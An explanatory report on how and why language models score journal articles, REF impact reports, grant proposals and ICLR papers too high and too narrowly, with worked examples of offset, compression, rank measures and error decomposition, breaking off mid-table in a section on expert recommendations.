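# Why language models score academic work too high, and how their scores can be corrected

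## What does it mean for a language model to score academic work too high?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text and responds to written requests with text of its own. In recent years, researchers have tried using these models to grade journal articles, conference papers and grant applications, which academics normally do. The models' grades tend to be higher than those experts give the same work, and closer together. They still rank the work partly correctly, with the pieces experts prefer appearing more often near the top than near the bottom.

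The harm done by generous grades depends on how they are used. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to pick out proposals with little chance of success, which humans then check. A model that added half a point to every proposal's score would still pick out the same weakest tenth. But the extra half point would mislead a university department that used the model's grades to predict those a national panel would award.

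### How a model comes to give a grade

Thelwall (2024), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, tested a procedure that later studies of journal articles have refined. He used the published guidelines for expert assessors in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of research at UK universities, almost word for word as ChatGPT's standing instructions. He then uploaded 51 of his own articles and typed "score this" for each. At first he put all the articles into one conversation, and ChatGPT returned long runs of the same score, apparently because earlier articles influenced the scores of later ones. He fixed this by starting a new conversation for each article.

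By 2025 the instructions were a page and a half long, as Thelwall and Yang describe in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). The instructions give the model the role of an academic expert, define the four REF grades, explain the criteria and give examples of what might raise or lower an article's grade. The request comes next, with the words "Score this journal article:" followed by the title and abstract.

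The model often grades an article without its main text. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 58 articles from one university department, with and without the main text. Either way, the models' scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings. Because the abstract was enough, the researchers concluded that the models' scores are guesses based on patterns in the text, not evaluations of the research in the usual sense.

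The model normally replies with a short report that includes a grade, often at the end, and researchers have to turn that report into a number. In *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT* (2024), a program searches the text for the star rating and passes unclear cases to a human. If the model grades originality, significance and rigour separately but gives no overall grade, the score is the average of the three. When a reply gave two possible grades, Thelwall recorded the midpoint.

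A language model can give different grades when the same request is repeated, because it chooses its words partly at random. Over 15 rounds, 50 of Thelwall's 51 articles received at least two different grades. Researchers therefore repeat the request and average the grades. Thelwall and Yang explain that this adds information, because thirty replies of 3 suggest a firm 3, while twenty-five replies of 3 and five of 4 average 3.17 and suggest a slightly better article. In Thelwall's test, a single round of grades had an average correlation of 0.281 with his own grades, on a measure where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The average of 15 rounds reached 0.509. Averaging improved the sorting of the articles but brought the grades no closer to his, as the typical distance between them stayed at 0.80 of a star.

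Running a model several times on each article is still standard practice. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) ran three versions of ChatGPT at least five times each on every article and pooled the results.

Studies of conference papers usually give the model the full paper and imitate the conference's review form. The prompts printed in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) name the conference, list its ratings with a label for each, and require the model to answer with one of the listed numbers. The labels do not always match the ones human reviewers see. In the prompt for the machine-learning conference ICLR, a 6 is labeled "Accept", but ICLR's reviewers use 6 for a paper marginally above the acceptance threshold. This mismatch could by itself shift the model's scores.

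### The two scales in common use

The REF grades research from 1* to 4*. The REF (2022) guide to the results of the 2021 round defines 4* as world-leading, 3* as internationally excellent but short of the highest standards, 2* as internationally recognised and 1* as nationally recognised. Work below that level is unclassified. Assessors judge articles, books and other outputs on three criteria: originality (what is new in the aims, methods or findings), significance (the actual or likely value of the work to scholarship or society) and rigour (how far a reader can rely on the findings). Normally, two assessors from the field agree on a grade, and the panels hold calibration exercises beforehand to align their standards.

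The REF also uses the same stars to grade reports on the effects of research outside universities and departments' research environments. Panels judge the reports by reach and significance, so 3* for a report means "very considerable impacts". They judge the environments by vitality and sustainability.

Machine-learning conferences rate papers to decide which to accept. Researchers favour the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as a source of data because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that each submission typically gets three to five reviewers. They score soundness, presentation and contribution, state how confident they are, and give an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the overall rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A 1 is a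 strong reject, a 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold, a 6 is marginally above it, and a 10 means that the conference should highlight the paper.

ICLR has since changed its rating scale twice, to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026 and to four levels for 2027, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). A model's ratings therefore need to be compared with human ratings on the same year's scale.

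A REF grade describes a level of quality, while an ICLR rating is largely a recommendation to accept or reject, and human ratings cluster around the line between the two. Arbuzov and colleagues found that six in ten ratings in the first round of ICLR 2025 reviews were a 5 or a 6. Papers averaged 4.78 before their authors replied to reviewers. A language model that added one point to every rating would lift the average paper from just under "marginally below" almost to "marginally above". *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates, using a simple model of ICLR 2026, that even moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single level would reverse the decision on about 30% of submissions.

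### Offset, compression and wrong order

Suppose experts score five articles 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, and a model scores the same articles 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5. The experts' scores are the reference scores, and the model's uncorrected scores are the raw scores.

| Article | Reference score | Raw score | Difference | Raw score less 0.46 | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.7 | +1.2 | 2.24 | +0.74 |
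| B | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 | 2.44 | +0.44 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 2.54 | +0.04 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 | 2.74 | −0.26 |
| E | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.04 | −0.96 |
| Mean | 2.60 | 3.06 | +0.46 | 2.60 | 0.00 |

The mean raw score exceeds the mean reference score by 0.46. This difference is the offset, or positive bias, which is what people usually mean when they call a model too generous. It describes the set as a whole, and a single article can still score too low. Article E, the best of the five, is scored half a point below its reference score.

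Subtracting 0.46 from every raw score makes the model's mean equal to the experts', but most of the error remains. The model's scores still span only 0.8 points, while the experts' span 2.5, a difference called compression. The weakest article is still scored 0.74 too high, and the strongest is now scored almost a full point too low. The typical error falls only from 0.66 to 0.49. To close the remaining gap, a correction has to stretch the scores as well as shift them.

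The model ranks the five articles in the same order as the experts. Suppose we swap its scores for A and E, so that the weakest article gets 3.5 and the strongest 2.7. The mean is still 3.06 and the span still 0.8, so the offset and the compression do not change. But Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, drops from 1 to −0.6. Shifting or stretching the whole scale cannot put A back below E.

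A single measure of agreement can miss any of this. Thelwall describes a model that gives 1* to every article the REF graded 3*, and 2* to every article the REF graded 4*. The correlation would be a perfect 1, although every grade is two stars too low. An average can also hide errors on individual articles. ChatGPT's grades for Thelwall's articles averaged 3*, a quarter of a star above his own average of 2.75*, but its grade for a single article typically differed from his by more than three times that much.

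The faults can also occur separately in real data. In one funding call with 524 applications, human reviewers gave an average of 4.37 on a scale of 1 to 6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82. Thelwall and colleagues scored the same applications with Gemma 3 12B, a downloadable model from Google. With short instructions, its average was 4.36 but its standard deviation was only 0.23, so its scores were severely compressed with almost no offset. Longer instructions raised the average to 4.64 and hardly changed the spread. Most other combinations of model and instructions in the study had both faults. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found that stricter instructions removed most of one model's offset on ICLR papers but left its ordering nearly unchanged.

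### What a score of 3.05 can tell

Because of compression, a raw score may mean little by itself. Langfeldt and colleagues call a score of 3.05 almost useless until it is converted to a percentile rank, such as the top 10% of the model's scores for a set of articles. Read literally on the REF scale, 3.05 means slightly better than internationally excellent. In the invented example, it would fall between the model's scores for articles C and D, which the experts scored 2.5 and 3.

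The same average score can also rank high with one model and low with another. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the 58 articles as PDF files, 30 times each, 95.2% of the replies were a 3 and almost none were higher, so an average of 3.05 would have put an article near the top. ChatGPT's averages for the full texts ranged from 2.89 to about 4, so 3.05 would have been near the bottom.

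For this reason, *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) converts ChatGPT's scores and REF scores into percentile ranks within each field, then compares the ranks rather than the raw scores.

Ranks have limits too. They depend on differences between scores, so when nearly every reply is a 3, the few other replies determine the order of the articles. If scores pile up at the top of the scale, the articles with those scores become indistinguishable. An article's rank also depends on which other articles are in the set. Universities choose what they submit to the REF, so an article in the bottom tenth of a REF set may still be good work.

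### Too high compared with what?

Research quality has no agreed true value that could settle whether the model or the experts are right. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) suggests defining a "correct" score as the average, or the most common, score that a large group of experts would give. Studies have to use rougher estimates. For ICLR papers, Qin and colleagues use the mean score of three to five reviewers. The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only the share of each submission at each grade, so for REF articles Thelwall and Yang use the average score of the department that submitted the article. Thelwall's first test relied on his opinion of his own work, which he tried to keep conservative.

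Experts also disagree with one another. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same ICLR 2027 paper correlate at only 0.19. Among the grant reviewers the figure was about 0.24. This disagreement adds far more uncertainty to the papers' ranking than to their average score, because harsh and lenient reviews largely cancel out over thousands of papers. We can therefore be quite certain of an offset even when nobody can say which of two papers is better. Disagreement among the experts also partly explains a low rank correlation between model and experts. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) therefore recommends judging a model against the variation among real reviewers rather than against one supposedly correct score per paper.

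Habits that experts share do not cancel out. Grant reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, and experts tend to give qualitative research lower scores. If those lower scores are unfair, a model that doesn't share the habit will appear to overrate qualitative research, and we cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the experts' scores are too low or the model's are too high.

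The result even depends on whether a model's scores are compared with the same reviewers' first or final ratings. Kargaran and colleagues report that the average rating at ICLR 2025 rose from 4.78 to 5.15 after authors responded to their reviews. A model that gave those papers an average of 5.5 would be 0.72 too high against the first ratings and 0.35 too high against the final ones.

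## How is the bias measured against reference scores?

Researchers pair each raw score with the reference score for the same item, then summarise the differences. No single summary separates offset, compression and wrong order, so the choice of measure affects which faults researchers can find. In the formulas below, m is the model's score for an item, h is the human score, n is the number of items, and Σ sums over all items.

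### Measures of error and agreement

The mean signed error is the offset itself:

mean signed error = Σ(m − h) / n

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean signed error, so a value near zero doesn't show that the scores are right. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 22 language models on school essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. One of them, Kimi K2.6, had a mean signed error of −0.01 but compressed the scores as the others did.

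The mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error:

mean absolute error = Σ|m − h| / n

The mean absolute error measures how far a typical score is from its reference score, but it doesn't separate the three faults. It can also favour a model whose scores all stay close to the average. In the earlier example of five articles, a program that gave every article the experts' mean of 2.6 would have a mean absolute error of 0.72, although its scores would not distinguish between any two articles.

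Spearman's rho measures order alone. We rank the items by human score and again by model score, give tied items the average of the ranks they share, and correlate the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's tau-b also measures order, but takes the items two at a time:

tau-b = (C − D) / √(Pₘ × Pₕ)

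C is the number of pairs that the model and the humans put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Pₘ is the number of pairs in which the model gives the two items different scores, and Pₕ is the same count for the humans. Rho and tau-b are not interchangeable. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports a median rho of 0.494 and a median tau-b of 0.450 for the same sets of scores.

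Neither coefficient is affected by an offset or compression, but a ceiling lowers both because it creates ties. If a model gave the best of the five articles a 4 and the other four a 3, it would put no pair in the wrong order, but rho would fall to 0.71 and tau-b to 0.63.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, compares the model's disagreement with the humans to the disagreement we would expect by chance:

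kappa = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), with w = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

The sums run over every combination of a human score i and a model score j on a scale with K levels. O is the number of items with that combination, and E is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the weights are squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Kappa is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

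Earth mover's distance compares the two distributions of scores without pairing the items. It is the average distance we would have to move the model's scores along the scale to reproduce the human distribution. On a whole-number scale:

earth mover's distance = Σ|Fₘ(k) − Fₕ(k)|

where the sum runs over the levels k, and Fₘ(k) and Fₕ(k) are the shares of model and human scores at or below k. When both lists are equally long, we can also sort each from lowest to highest and average the gaps. Subasic and colleagues use this measure because a correction can achieve a low mean absolute error by pulling every score towards the average, which leaves the spread wrong.

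The table applies these measures to the same five articles, first with the model's raw scores and then after subtracting their offset of 0.46. The last column takes the experts' scores and swaps those of the weakest and strongest articles. Kappa normally needs whole-number levels, so its chance figure here comes from pairing every human score with every model score.

| Measure | Raw scores: offset and compression | Raw scores less 0.46: compression only | Experts' scores with two swapped: wrong order only |
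|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | +0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.66 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.46 | 0.57 | −0.69 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Mean signed error detects only the offset, and the two rank correlations detect only the wrong order. Earth mover's distance detects offset and compression but not the wrong order, so it is zero in the last column even though the weakest article has the top score there. All three faults change mean absolute error and kappa, but neither measure shows which fault is present.

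### Splitting the squared error into three parts

The mean squared error, Σ(m − h)² / n, also mixes the three faults, but we can split it into one part for each. The average of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Applied to the errors m − h, this gives:

mean squared error = (mean of m − mean of h)² + variance of (m − h)

The variance of a difference depends on the two standard deviations, SD(m) and SD(h), and on r, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the scores:

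variance of (m − h) = SD(m)² + SD(h)² − 2 × r × SD(m) × SD(h)

Subtracting 2 × SD(m) × SD(h) from the right-hand side and adding it back turns the first two terms into a square:

mean squared error = (mean of m − mean of h)² + (SD(m) − SD(h))² + 2 × SD(m) × SD(h) × (1 − r)

The standard deviations divide by n, not n − 1. The first term is the squared offset, the second is the difference in spread, and the third is the error due to imperfect correlation. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi and Salam, 2000) used this split to compare simulations with measurements. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves it again for machine learning and notes that it holds for any prediction method.

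For the five articles, the mean squared error of the raw scores is 0.558. Compression (the difference in spread) contributes 0.345 of this, generosity (the offset) contributes 0.212, and imperfect correlation contributes 0.001.

A linear transformation replaces each score m with a + c × m. Changing a shifts only the model's mean, so the right value of a removes the first term without changing the other two. A positive c multiplies SD(m) by c, which changes the second term and removes it if the two standard deviations become equal. The correlation r stays the same because it is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and c multiplies the numerator and denominator equally.

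The third term does change, however, because it contains SD(m). Stretching poorly ordered scores enlarges their errors of order too, and can make the total error worse. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* uses another way of splitting the error that allows for this:

mean squared error = (mean of m − mean of h)² + (SD(m) − r × SD(h))² + (1 − r²) × SD(h)²

No shift or stretch can change the last term, so it is the smallest mean squared error that a linear transformation can reach. With a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the variance in the human scores would remain as error. To reach that minimum, the corrected scores must spread only half as widely as the human scores. A correction that minimises squared error therefore has to leave the scores somewhat compressed.

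### What kappa hides

The same algebra explains why kappa can't identify a fault. The squared difference expected by chance is the squared offset plus the two variances, so quadratic weighted kappa becomes:

kappa = 2 × r × SD(m) × SD(h) / (SD(m)² + SD(h)² + offset²)

*Metric Hub* (2026) gives this formula for Lin's concordance coefficient, a measure of agreement for continuous scores. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1. A model that scores every paper one point higher than the humans do has a kappa of 0.67. A model with no offset and a perfect correlation has the same kappa if its scores spread only 38% as widely as the humans', and so does a model with the right mean and spread but a correlation of 0.67. Subtracting one point from every score would make the first model match the humans exactly, but it would reduce the other two models' agreement with them.

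Kappa also depends on how varied the scores are. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a case in which two sets of ratings matched exactly for 78.6% of the items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance. Nearly all the ratings were the same, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. This matters for research assessment, where most grades may be a 3 or a 4.

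Simple agreement rates have the opposite weakness. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the downloadable models came within one point of the human score for 82% to 95% of the essays, but matched it exactly for only 36% to 49%. Since 85% of the human scores were a 2, 3 or 4, a model could come within a point of most of them by always answering 3. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends publishing the distribution of scores along with kappa and a plain measure such as mean absolute error.

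### References for single papers

Researchers can use any of these measures when every article has a human score on a known scale. Langfeldt and colleagues used private ratings from a department preparing for the REF. Two of the author's colleagues reviewed each article, and the department's REF management team agreed on a rating. But the team gave authors an informal, non-numerical indication of the likely score. The researchers translated these indications into four levels, which they labelled 1* to 4* for convenience. They could test whether the models put the articles in the right order, but comparing the models' average with the human average would not have given a meaningful offset.

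Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, used a larger set of 2,780 health and life science articles. Thelwall scored every article himself on a nine-point scale, although he was not an expert in the six fields. He then adjusted the scores to make their averages similar to the REF's. An offset from his scores is therefore mostly an offset from the REF averages, but the ranking of the articles is his own judgement.

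Each conference paper has several independent ratings, but an average of three or four is still a noisy reference. Suppose two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate at 0.2, close to the estimate by Arbuzov and colleagues for ICLR. If the reviewers' errors are independent, even scores that perfectly predicted the average of a very large panel would correlate at only 0.71 with the average of four reviewers.

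Averaging also narrows the spread of the human scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.74 for human reviewers' ratings of ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers with little sign of AI-written text. If ratings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.2, averages of four ratings would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Model scores with that spread would look compressed next to individual ratings but not next to the averages. Averaging a model's replies narrows their spread in the same way, so a study of compression needs to state how many scores went into each average.

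### Departmental averages

For REF articles, researchers usually have to use departmental averages, because the REF destroyed the individual scores. If 90% of a department's outputs received 4* and 10% received 3*, Thelwall and Mohammadi give each of its articles a reference score of 3.9. If several departments submitted the same article, they use the mean of those departments' averages.

These averages are good enough for measuring an offset, because replacing every article's score with its department's average doesn't change the overall mean, which we can then compare with the model's. This works for a field as well as for the whole REF, provided that the articles are a fair sample of each department's work. However, the published averages also cover books and other outputs. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, avoided most of this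 problem by using averages for journal articles alone, from an earlier project.

Correlations with departmental averages are weaker than correlations with the articles' own scores would be. Suppose the model treats equally good articles alike, whichever department they come from, and its scores rise linearly with the human scores. Then:

correlation with departmental averages = correlation with article scores × correlation between article scores and departmental averages

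If a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with the true REF scores, and those correlate at 0.4 with the departmental averages, a study that compares the model's scores with the averages will find a correlation of only 0.2. This comparison can still show which of two models ranks the articles better within a field.

Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the last factor by simulation. They took up to 200 articles per field, normally 100 from the highest-scoring departments and 100 from the lowest. They drew random grades for each department's articles, based on the published share of its outputs at each grade, and correlated these grades with the departmental averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations. The average is the correlation that a perfect scorer would reach if the department did not influence its scores.

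In several fields, ChatGPT's correlation came very close to this maximum. Taken at face value, this would mean ChatGPT ranked the articles almost exactly as the REF assessors did, which Thelwall and Yaghi consider implausible. The correlations may be high because strong departments write more ambitious abstracts, or because departments do different kinds of research. In psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, where the correlation was 0.78, the top department's articles were mostly neuroscience, while the low-scoring departments contributed social science. A model that simply gave technical work higher scores would do well in this comparison. The published REF results may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, although its reports never mentioned them.

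Choosing extreme departments also raised the correlations. The two groups' averages were about 3.5 and 2.5, so the test shows little about whether ChatGPT can separate departments of similar quality.

Departmental averages can't measure errors on individual articles. Suppose half of a department's articles deserve 3* and half deserve 4*, so each is given the average, 3.5, as its reference score. A model that graded every article correctly would have a mean absolute error of 0.5, while one that gave them all 3.5 would have an error of zero despite being half a star wrong on each. The averages also vary less than the scores of individual articles, which makes compression harder to see.

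Departmental averages are a poor basis for correcting individual scores. A correction fitted to them predicts a department's average, so it will rarely produce a 1 or a 4. Researchers could instead use the published shares to give the right number of articles each grade, but they could not check whether each grade went to the right articles.

Some REF material avoids part of the problem. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2024) scored reports on the effects of research outside universities, for which the REF also published only departmental results. Averaging ChatGPT's scores by department meant that both sides of the comparison were departmental averages. The highest correlation in any field was 0.56 for single reports and 0.71 for departments. The higher figure measures how well ChatGPT ranks departments, and we can't assume that it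 ranks individual reports equally well. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) compared ChatGPT's scores for departments' statements about their research environments with expert scores for the same environments.

### Grouping papers by a noisy human score

Noise in the human ratings can make it badly misleading to group papers by those ratings and compare the model's average score with the humans' in each group. We might make this comparison to find out whether the model overscores weak papers by more than other papers.

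Suppose ratings average 5, all reviewers use the scale in the same way, and two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate at 0.2. Some of the papers that one reviewer rated 3 are weak, and others were judged too harshly. A second reviewer would on average rate these papers 5 + 0.2 × (3 − 5) = 4.6, which looks 1.6 points too generous. For papers that the first reviewer rated 8, the second would average 5.6 and look 2.4 points too harsh. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks like compression, although the second reviewer is no more generous or cautious than the first.

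Grouping papers by the average score of several reviewers reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Under the same assumptions, papers that got an average of 3 from four reviewers would get about a 4 from a fifth reviewer.

Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside one randomly chosen human review of each ICLR paper. They used that review only to sort the papers into groups, then compared the remaining human reviews with those that showed signs of AI assistance. In the example above, the remaining human reviews of papers in the 3 group would average 4.6. A model that reproduced the average human judgement of each paper would also average 4.6, so it would no longer appear too generous. In the lowest group, AI-assisted reviews were still 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews, which regression to the mean can't explain.

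The groups are still imprecise, because many papers in the lowest group are not weak. We can allow for this by comparing how quickly the human and model scores rise from group to group. Suppose the remaining human ratings rise by 0.2 for every extra point in the set-aside review, while a model's scores rise by 0.05. The noise in the set-aside review reduces both slopes by the same proportion, so as quality increases, the model's scores rise only a quarter as fast as the human ratings.

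Rangel and Davalos grouped the essays by human score, which allows a similar check. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. The human scores averaged about 2.9, and earlier research found a kappa of 0.745 between human raters. If we treat that kappa as a correlation, a second human rater would average about 5.2 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. Noise in the human scores therefore explains some of the models' apparent compression, but far from all of it.

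### Human agreement as the yardstick

To judge a model's kappa or correlation, we also need to know how well humans agree with each other. In the essay study, the best downloadable model had a kappa of 0.604. Human raters had a kappa of 0.745, which is a fairer target than 1.

For a fair comparison, the model and the human must be measured against the same reference. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, each reviewer's scores will correlate at about 0.32 with the average of four others, because averaging removes some of the noise. A model exactly as good as one reviewer would also correlate at about 0.32 with that average. If a study compared this figure with the 0.2 between two individual reviewers, the model would wrongly appear better than a human. To prevent this, we can leave one reviewer out and compare both that reviewer's scores and the model's with the average of the rest.

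Human agreement is a weaker benchmark for mean absolute error. With a standard deviation of 1.74, a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers and roughly bell-shaped ratings, two reviewers of the same paper would differ by about 1.8 points on average. A program that gave every paper the average rating would differ from a reviewer by only about 1.4 points on average. A model's error can therefore be smaller than the difference between two humans even if it cannot tell good papers from bad ones.

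## How large is the bias for published research and its claimed impact?

Language models overrate published work most clearly when they score documents that departments wrote to win a high grade. Their scores for journal articles are often close to 3 on the REF scale, which is too high only for articles that deserve a lower score.

### Impact reports and environment statements

In REF 2021, reports on the effects of research outside universities counted for a quarter of a department's result. Each report is a five-page case study with a 100-word summary, a description of the research, a 750-word account of its impact, and lists of references and supporting sources. Kousha and Thelwall gave 6,220 of these reports to ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small and cheap version of ChatGPT, using the REF's guidelines for assessors as instructions. They tested five amounts of text, from the title alone to the whole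 report, and averaged five scores per report for each amount. The reference mean, based on the departments' published results, was 3.24.

| Text given to ChatGPT | Mean raw score | Offset | Correlation with departmental averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 3.455 | +0.22 | 0.235 |
| Title and summary | 3.852 | +0.61 | 0.337 |
| Title, summary and account of the impact | 3.993 | +0.75 | 0.140 |
| The same, plus the description of the research | 3.996 | +0.76 | 0.147 |
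| Whole report | 3.996 | +0.76 | 0.175 |

The top grade is 4, so the offset could not exceed 0.76. When given the whole report, ChatGPT nearly reached that limit, giving 99% of the reports a 4 in all five runs. The offset might have been larger if the scale had gone above 4.

The average also understates the error for weak reports. If nearly every report gets a 4, the score is right for reports that deserve a 4 but two stars too high for those that deserve a 2. When ChatGPT was given only the title, which contains almost no evidence of impact, its average score was still 0.22 above the reference mean. Stricter instructions lowered the scores for titles and summaries only slightly.

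When ChatGPT gave a report less than a 4, its reasons were not always convincing. Kousha and Thelwall read 100 randomly chosen replies. In some, ChatGPT reasonably criticised a report for lacking measurable outcomes. In another, it marked down a health project because the project mainly influenced surgery and had not transformed sectors outside health. In several, it gave a 3 without any specific criticism.

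Departments also submit statements about their research environments, which counted for 15% of the REF 2021 result. These statements cover strategy, staff, income, facilities and collaborations. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd used ChatGPT 4o-mini to score 1,872 of them. They told it from the start to act as "a very strict academic expert", allowed half points, and again averaged five scores.

The most common score was still a 4. The average was above 3.65 in each of the 34 fields, and ChatGPT's scores were much higher overall than the REF panels' for the same environments. The comparison is slightly uneven because the panels also had separate statistics on research income and doctoral degrees, while ChatGPT had only what each department chose to write about them.

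### Journal articles

Scores for journal articles are usually lower, but they cluster too. Langfeldt and colleagues' 58 articles from one university department show this well, because the department's reviewers had sorted them into four levels. The levels show how much the models' scores rise from one level to the next, though they can't give an offset. The table averages the full-text scores that the researchers list for each article.

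| Department's level | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 (highest) | 3.7 | 3.0 |

ChatGPT's average score rises by only 0.6 over the four levels, and Gemini's by about 0.1. ChatGPT-4o gave no article an average below 3. The three articles at the department's lowest level got 3.03, 3.10 and 3.17. Averages ranged from 3.00 to 3.77 at the second-lowest level and from 3.17 to 4.00 at the highest, so an article with an average of 3.5 could belong to any of the top three levels.

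Gemini's scores cluster at 3 rather than 4. This creates ties, as a ceiling would, even though the scale has a higher grade. It also means that outstanding work almost never gets a 4 from Gemini. ChatGPT gives high scores to most of the department's best articles, but also to many weaker ones.

Neither model turned serious criticism into a low score. The department's reviewers thought that one study could be useful where it was carried out but was unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini's review mentioned limits to the sample and to how far the findings would generalise, then credited the study with "international excellence". ChatGPT's review rated it just short of world-leading.

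Staff had put these articles forward as their best work, so some high scores were probably deserved. However, Thelwall and Mohammadi found the same shortage of low scores in a much larger set of health and life science articles. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. None gave a 1*, and they rarely gave a 2*. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in several steps before answering, gave more spread-out scores but were not clearly better at ranking the articles.

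A model that rarely gives low scores can still have an average close to the reference. When Thelwall and Yaghi compared ChatGPT 4o-mini with the REF on journal articles, its averages were clearly too high mainly in the health and natural sciences, too low in architecture and sport, and close to the REF's in most other fields. The reference mean was about 3 because they mixed articles from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments. A model that nearly always answers 3 would have almost no offset on these articles.

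The offset therefore depends on the articles as well as the model. Suppose a model's average is correct for articles that deserve a 3, but rises by only 0.25 for each extra star of quality. The model would average 2.9 on a set of articles that deserve 2.6 on average, which is 0.3 too high, and 3.1 on a set that deserves 3.4, which is 0.3 too low. An offset measured on one university's best work may not apply to an ordinary sample of journal articles.

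*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* reports scores for a more ordinary sample of 73,489 articles from 15 life science journals published by MDPI, a large Swiss publisher. Two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored every article five times. GPT-OSS averaged 2.46 from titles and abstracts and 2.61 from full texts, while Gemma averaged 2.69 and 2.94.

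These averages are lower than most averages for UK departments' selected work. The articles have no human scores, so we can't tell whether the averages are too high. But the two models' averages differ by 0.23 of a star on abstracts and 0.34 on full texts, so at least one model's scores must be inaccurate on average. The models' scores are much more consistent about which journals rank higher, with correlations of at least 0.93 between the journals' average scores across both models and both kinds of text.

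Longer texts raised the average score in this study, as they did for the impact reports and for Langfeldt and colleagues' articles. Comparing two models' offsets is therefore misleading if one model was given abstracts and the other full texts.

### Expert recommendations outside the REF

The REF is one country's assessment, with its own scale and a strong incentive for universities to submit only their best work. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a different kind of judgement, using H1 Connect, a platform where invited biomedical experts recommend published articles and rate them "Good", "Very Good" or "Exceptional". The models saw only abstracts. The results below are for instructions without example ratings.

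In the first test, the models had to separate articles that at least three experts had recommended from articles in the same journal issues that had no recommendations. Experts had recommended 53% of the 1,907 articles. Seven models recommended too many, from 66% for DeepSeek R1 to 93% for Llama 3.3-70B. GPT-5 recommended 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recommended only 6%.

The seven models may overrate articles less than these figures suggest. Experts on H1 Connect choose what to recommend, so a good article may have no recommendation because none of them read it. This can't explain why Gemini rejected more than nine in ten of the articles that several experts had recommended.

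The second test used 3,000 articles, each recommended by one expert, with about a third at each rating. The models had to predict the expert's rating, from 1 for "Good" to 3 for "Exceptional". The experts' mean rating was 2.0. Wu and colleagues report how many articles at each rating the models identified and how often each predicted rating was correct. We can use these figures to work out how often each model gave each rating.

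| Model | Mean rating | Most common rating | Spearman's rho with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.0 | 2 (98% of articles) | 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 2 (50%) | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.6 | 3 (65%) | 0.181 |
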